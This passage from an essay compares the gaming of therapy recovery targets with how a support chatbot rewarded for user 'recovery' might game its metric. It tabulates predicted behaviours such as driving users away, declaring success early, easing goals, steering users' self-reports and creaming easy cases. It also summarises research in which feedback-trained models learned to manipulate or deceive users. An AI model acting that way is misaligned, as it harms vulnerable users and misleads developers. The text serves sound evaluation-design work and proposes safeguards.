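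Suppose a woman began with a depression score of 17 and is now stuck at a true level of 11, just inside the clinical range. Her anxiety score is already low. With a typical error of about 2 points, she has roughly a 23% chance of scoring 9 or less in any given week. That is also her chance of counting as recovered if her therapist waits for a planned last session. If he instead ends treatment at the first score below 10, her chance of counting as recovered within six sessions rises to about 79%, even though she is just as depressed.

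Michael Scott, a British psychologist, has questioned the recovery figures more broadly. For *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)* (2018), titled after the service's former name, he assessed 90 of its patients with a standard diagnostic interview. He judged that 9.2% had fully recovered, whereas the service's own figure is around half. But he met these patients as an expert witness in injury claims. They are an unusual group with a reason to emphasise their symptoms, so his figure is not a fair estimate for the whole service. Still, the difference shows how much a recovery rate can depend on who asks the questions and what counts as recovery.

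NHS England's defence is that it collects scores at every session, which stops services from hiding failures by losing questionnaires, and that it advises against discharging people at the threshold. Frequent scoring deals well with missing data, but it also lets therapists end treatment just after a good score. The same scores would help an auditor detect this. If far more treatments end straight after a patient's first good score than a week or two later, the service has a pattern like the one at the Dutch thresholds and should have to explain it. It is uncertain how often therapists time endings this way and how much this raises the national recovery rate.

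### What a chatbot might learn to do

A developer might reward an assistant whenever a user reaches a graduation goal or stops asking for help. The table lists six ways the assistant could earn that reward without helping the user. These are predictions based on the human cases, and only the one about steering users' reports has some experimental support.

| Predicted behaviour | Closest human case | Main safeguard | What could still go wrong |
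|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes unpleasant, so that users leave | Providers who park hard cases | Count lost users as unknown | The unknown group may be too large to judge anything |
| Declares success early | Discharge after one good score | Follow-up months later | Slow relapses |
| Sets easy goals | Tests that a good spell can pass | Goals fixed before the help starts | The user's real problem may turn out to be different |
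| Steers users to report recovery | Councils that declare their own results | Follow-up by someone other than the assistant | Users may believe what the assistant told them |
| Favours users who would have improved anyway | Creaming | A control group | An average can hide neglect of hard cases |
| Pushes dependence onto another app | Providers who refer hard cases elsewhere | Follow-up that asks about all help | Users may not mention the other app |

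The assistant could do any of this without a plan, just as it could dismiss the accountant in her first week without one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some tests and led to subtler manipulation in others. The reward was approval, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would talk people into saying they had recovered. But a user's report of recovery is also a kind of feedback, and a developer who trained on it should expect similar manipulation.

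An obvious precaution is to have someone other than the assistant ask the question. If the assistant asks the accountant, "You're feeling much more confident now, aren't you?", she will probably agree out of politeness. A researcher who has never spoken to her is more likely to get an honest answer. However, if the assistant has spent three months telling her how far she has come, she may tell the researcher the same thing and believe it. The families in the English survey were more confident too, but their work and school attendance showed no measurable change. The researcher should therefore ask about events: how many presentations she has given since June, how many she has avoided, and whether anyone helped her the night before.

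That last question also covers the other app. An assistant could meet its target by sending her to a companion chatbot that reassures her every night. In the assistant's own logs, she would then appear to no longer need help. Referring someone elsewhere can be right, so a developer shouldn't penalise every referral. The follow-up has to establish whether she copes better or has only changed helpers, and it may well miss the nightly chats if she is embarrassed to mention them.

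Users who disappear are harder to score. Suppose 100 people use one version of an assistant, 60 answer the follow-up and 45 of them are well. If the developer counts the other 40 as unknown, the true share who are well is between 45% and 85%. With a second version, 90 of 100 users answer and 60 are well, so the share is between 60% and 70%. The developer can't tell which version is better, but can see that the first lost far more people, which may mean the assistant has become unpleasant. To choose between the versions, staff would have to trace some of the missing users.

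Fixing goals in advance would stop the assistant from making them easier in May because the accountant was struggling in April, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from suggesting an easy goal in March. Someone else could set the goals, as Kiresuk and Sherman recommended for therapists. This could be a separate model or a person who earns nothing from the result. But the accountant may discover in April that she is fine in front of clients and frightened only of her manager. It would then be silly to hold her to the original goal, so she should be free to change it, as long as the developer keeps the old goal and scores both.

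A control group is the best protection against taking credit for natural recovery. Suppose one version of the assistant mostly helps people with mild anxiety, and 80 in 100 get better, but 75 in 100 similar people get better without it. Another version works with severe cases, and 40 in 100 get better, compared with 20 in 100 without it. The second version produces 20 extra recoveries per 100 people and the first only 5, even though the first has twice as many successes. Day and colleagues point to a British pilot scheme on reoffending that paid only when its results were significantly better than those of a comparison group, and say a similar rule would have greatly improved Troubled Families.

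The comparison is fair only if the developer assigns users at random before the assistant can influence who takes part. Otherwise the assistant could offer a course of help mainly to people whose messages already sound more cheerful, which would make it look more effective than it is. It is also difficult to find people who will go without help when they can open another chatbot at any time. Even a true average gain could come entirely from the mild cases, so the developer should report results separately by how bad the problem was at the start, using narrower groups than the Work Programme did.

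The hardest rule to get right may be how to score a user's return. A developer might deduct points when a user comes back, assuming the first ending failed. The assistant would then score better if it made users reluctant to return, perhaps by praising them for never needing help again. That reluctance could harm people who get worse after support stops, so a return should carry no penalty.

Letting users return freely creates a loophole if the developer rewards each ending. An assistant that dismissed the accountant too soon could help her again in the autumn and collect a second reward, then a third the next spring. The developer can close this loophole by scoring each problem once, on a date set at the start, such as a year after she first asked for help. On that date, a researcher rather than the assistant checks how she manages presentations by herself. The number of times she came back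 doesn't affect the score, so the assistant gains nothing by discouraging her from returning or by ending early and starting again. The researcher might call during an unusually good or bad week, but over thousands of users such weeks would largely cancel out, provided the assistant can't tell when the call is coming and coach her for it.
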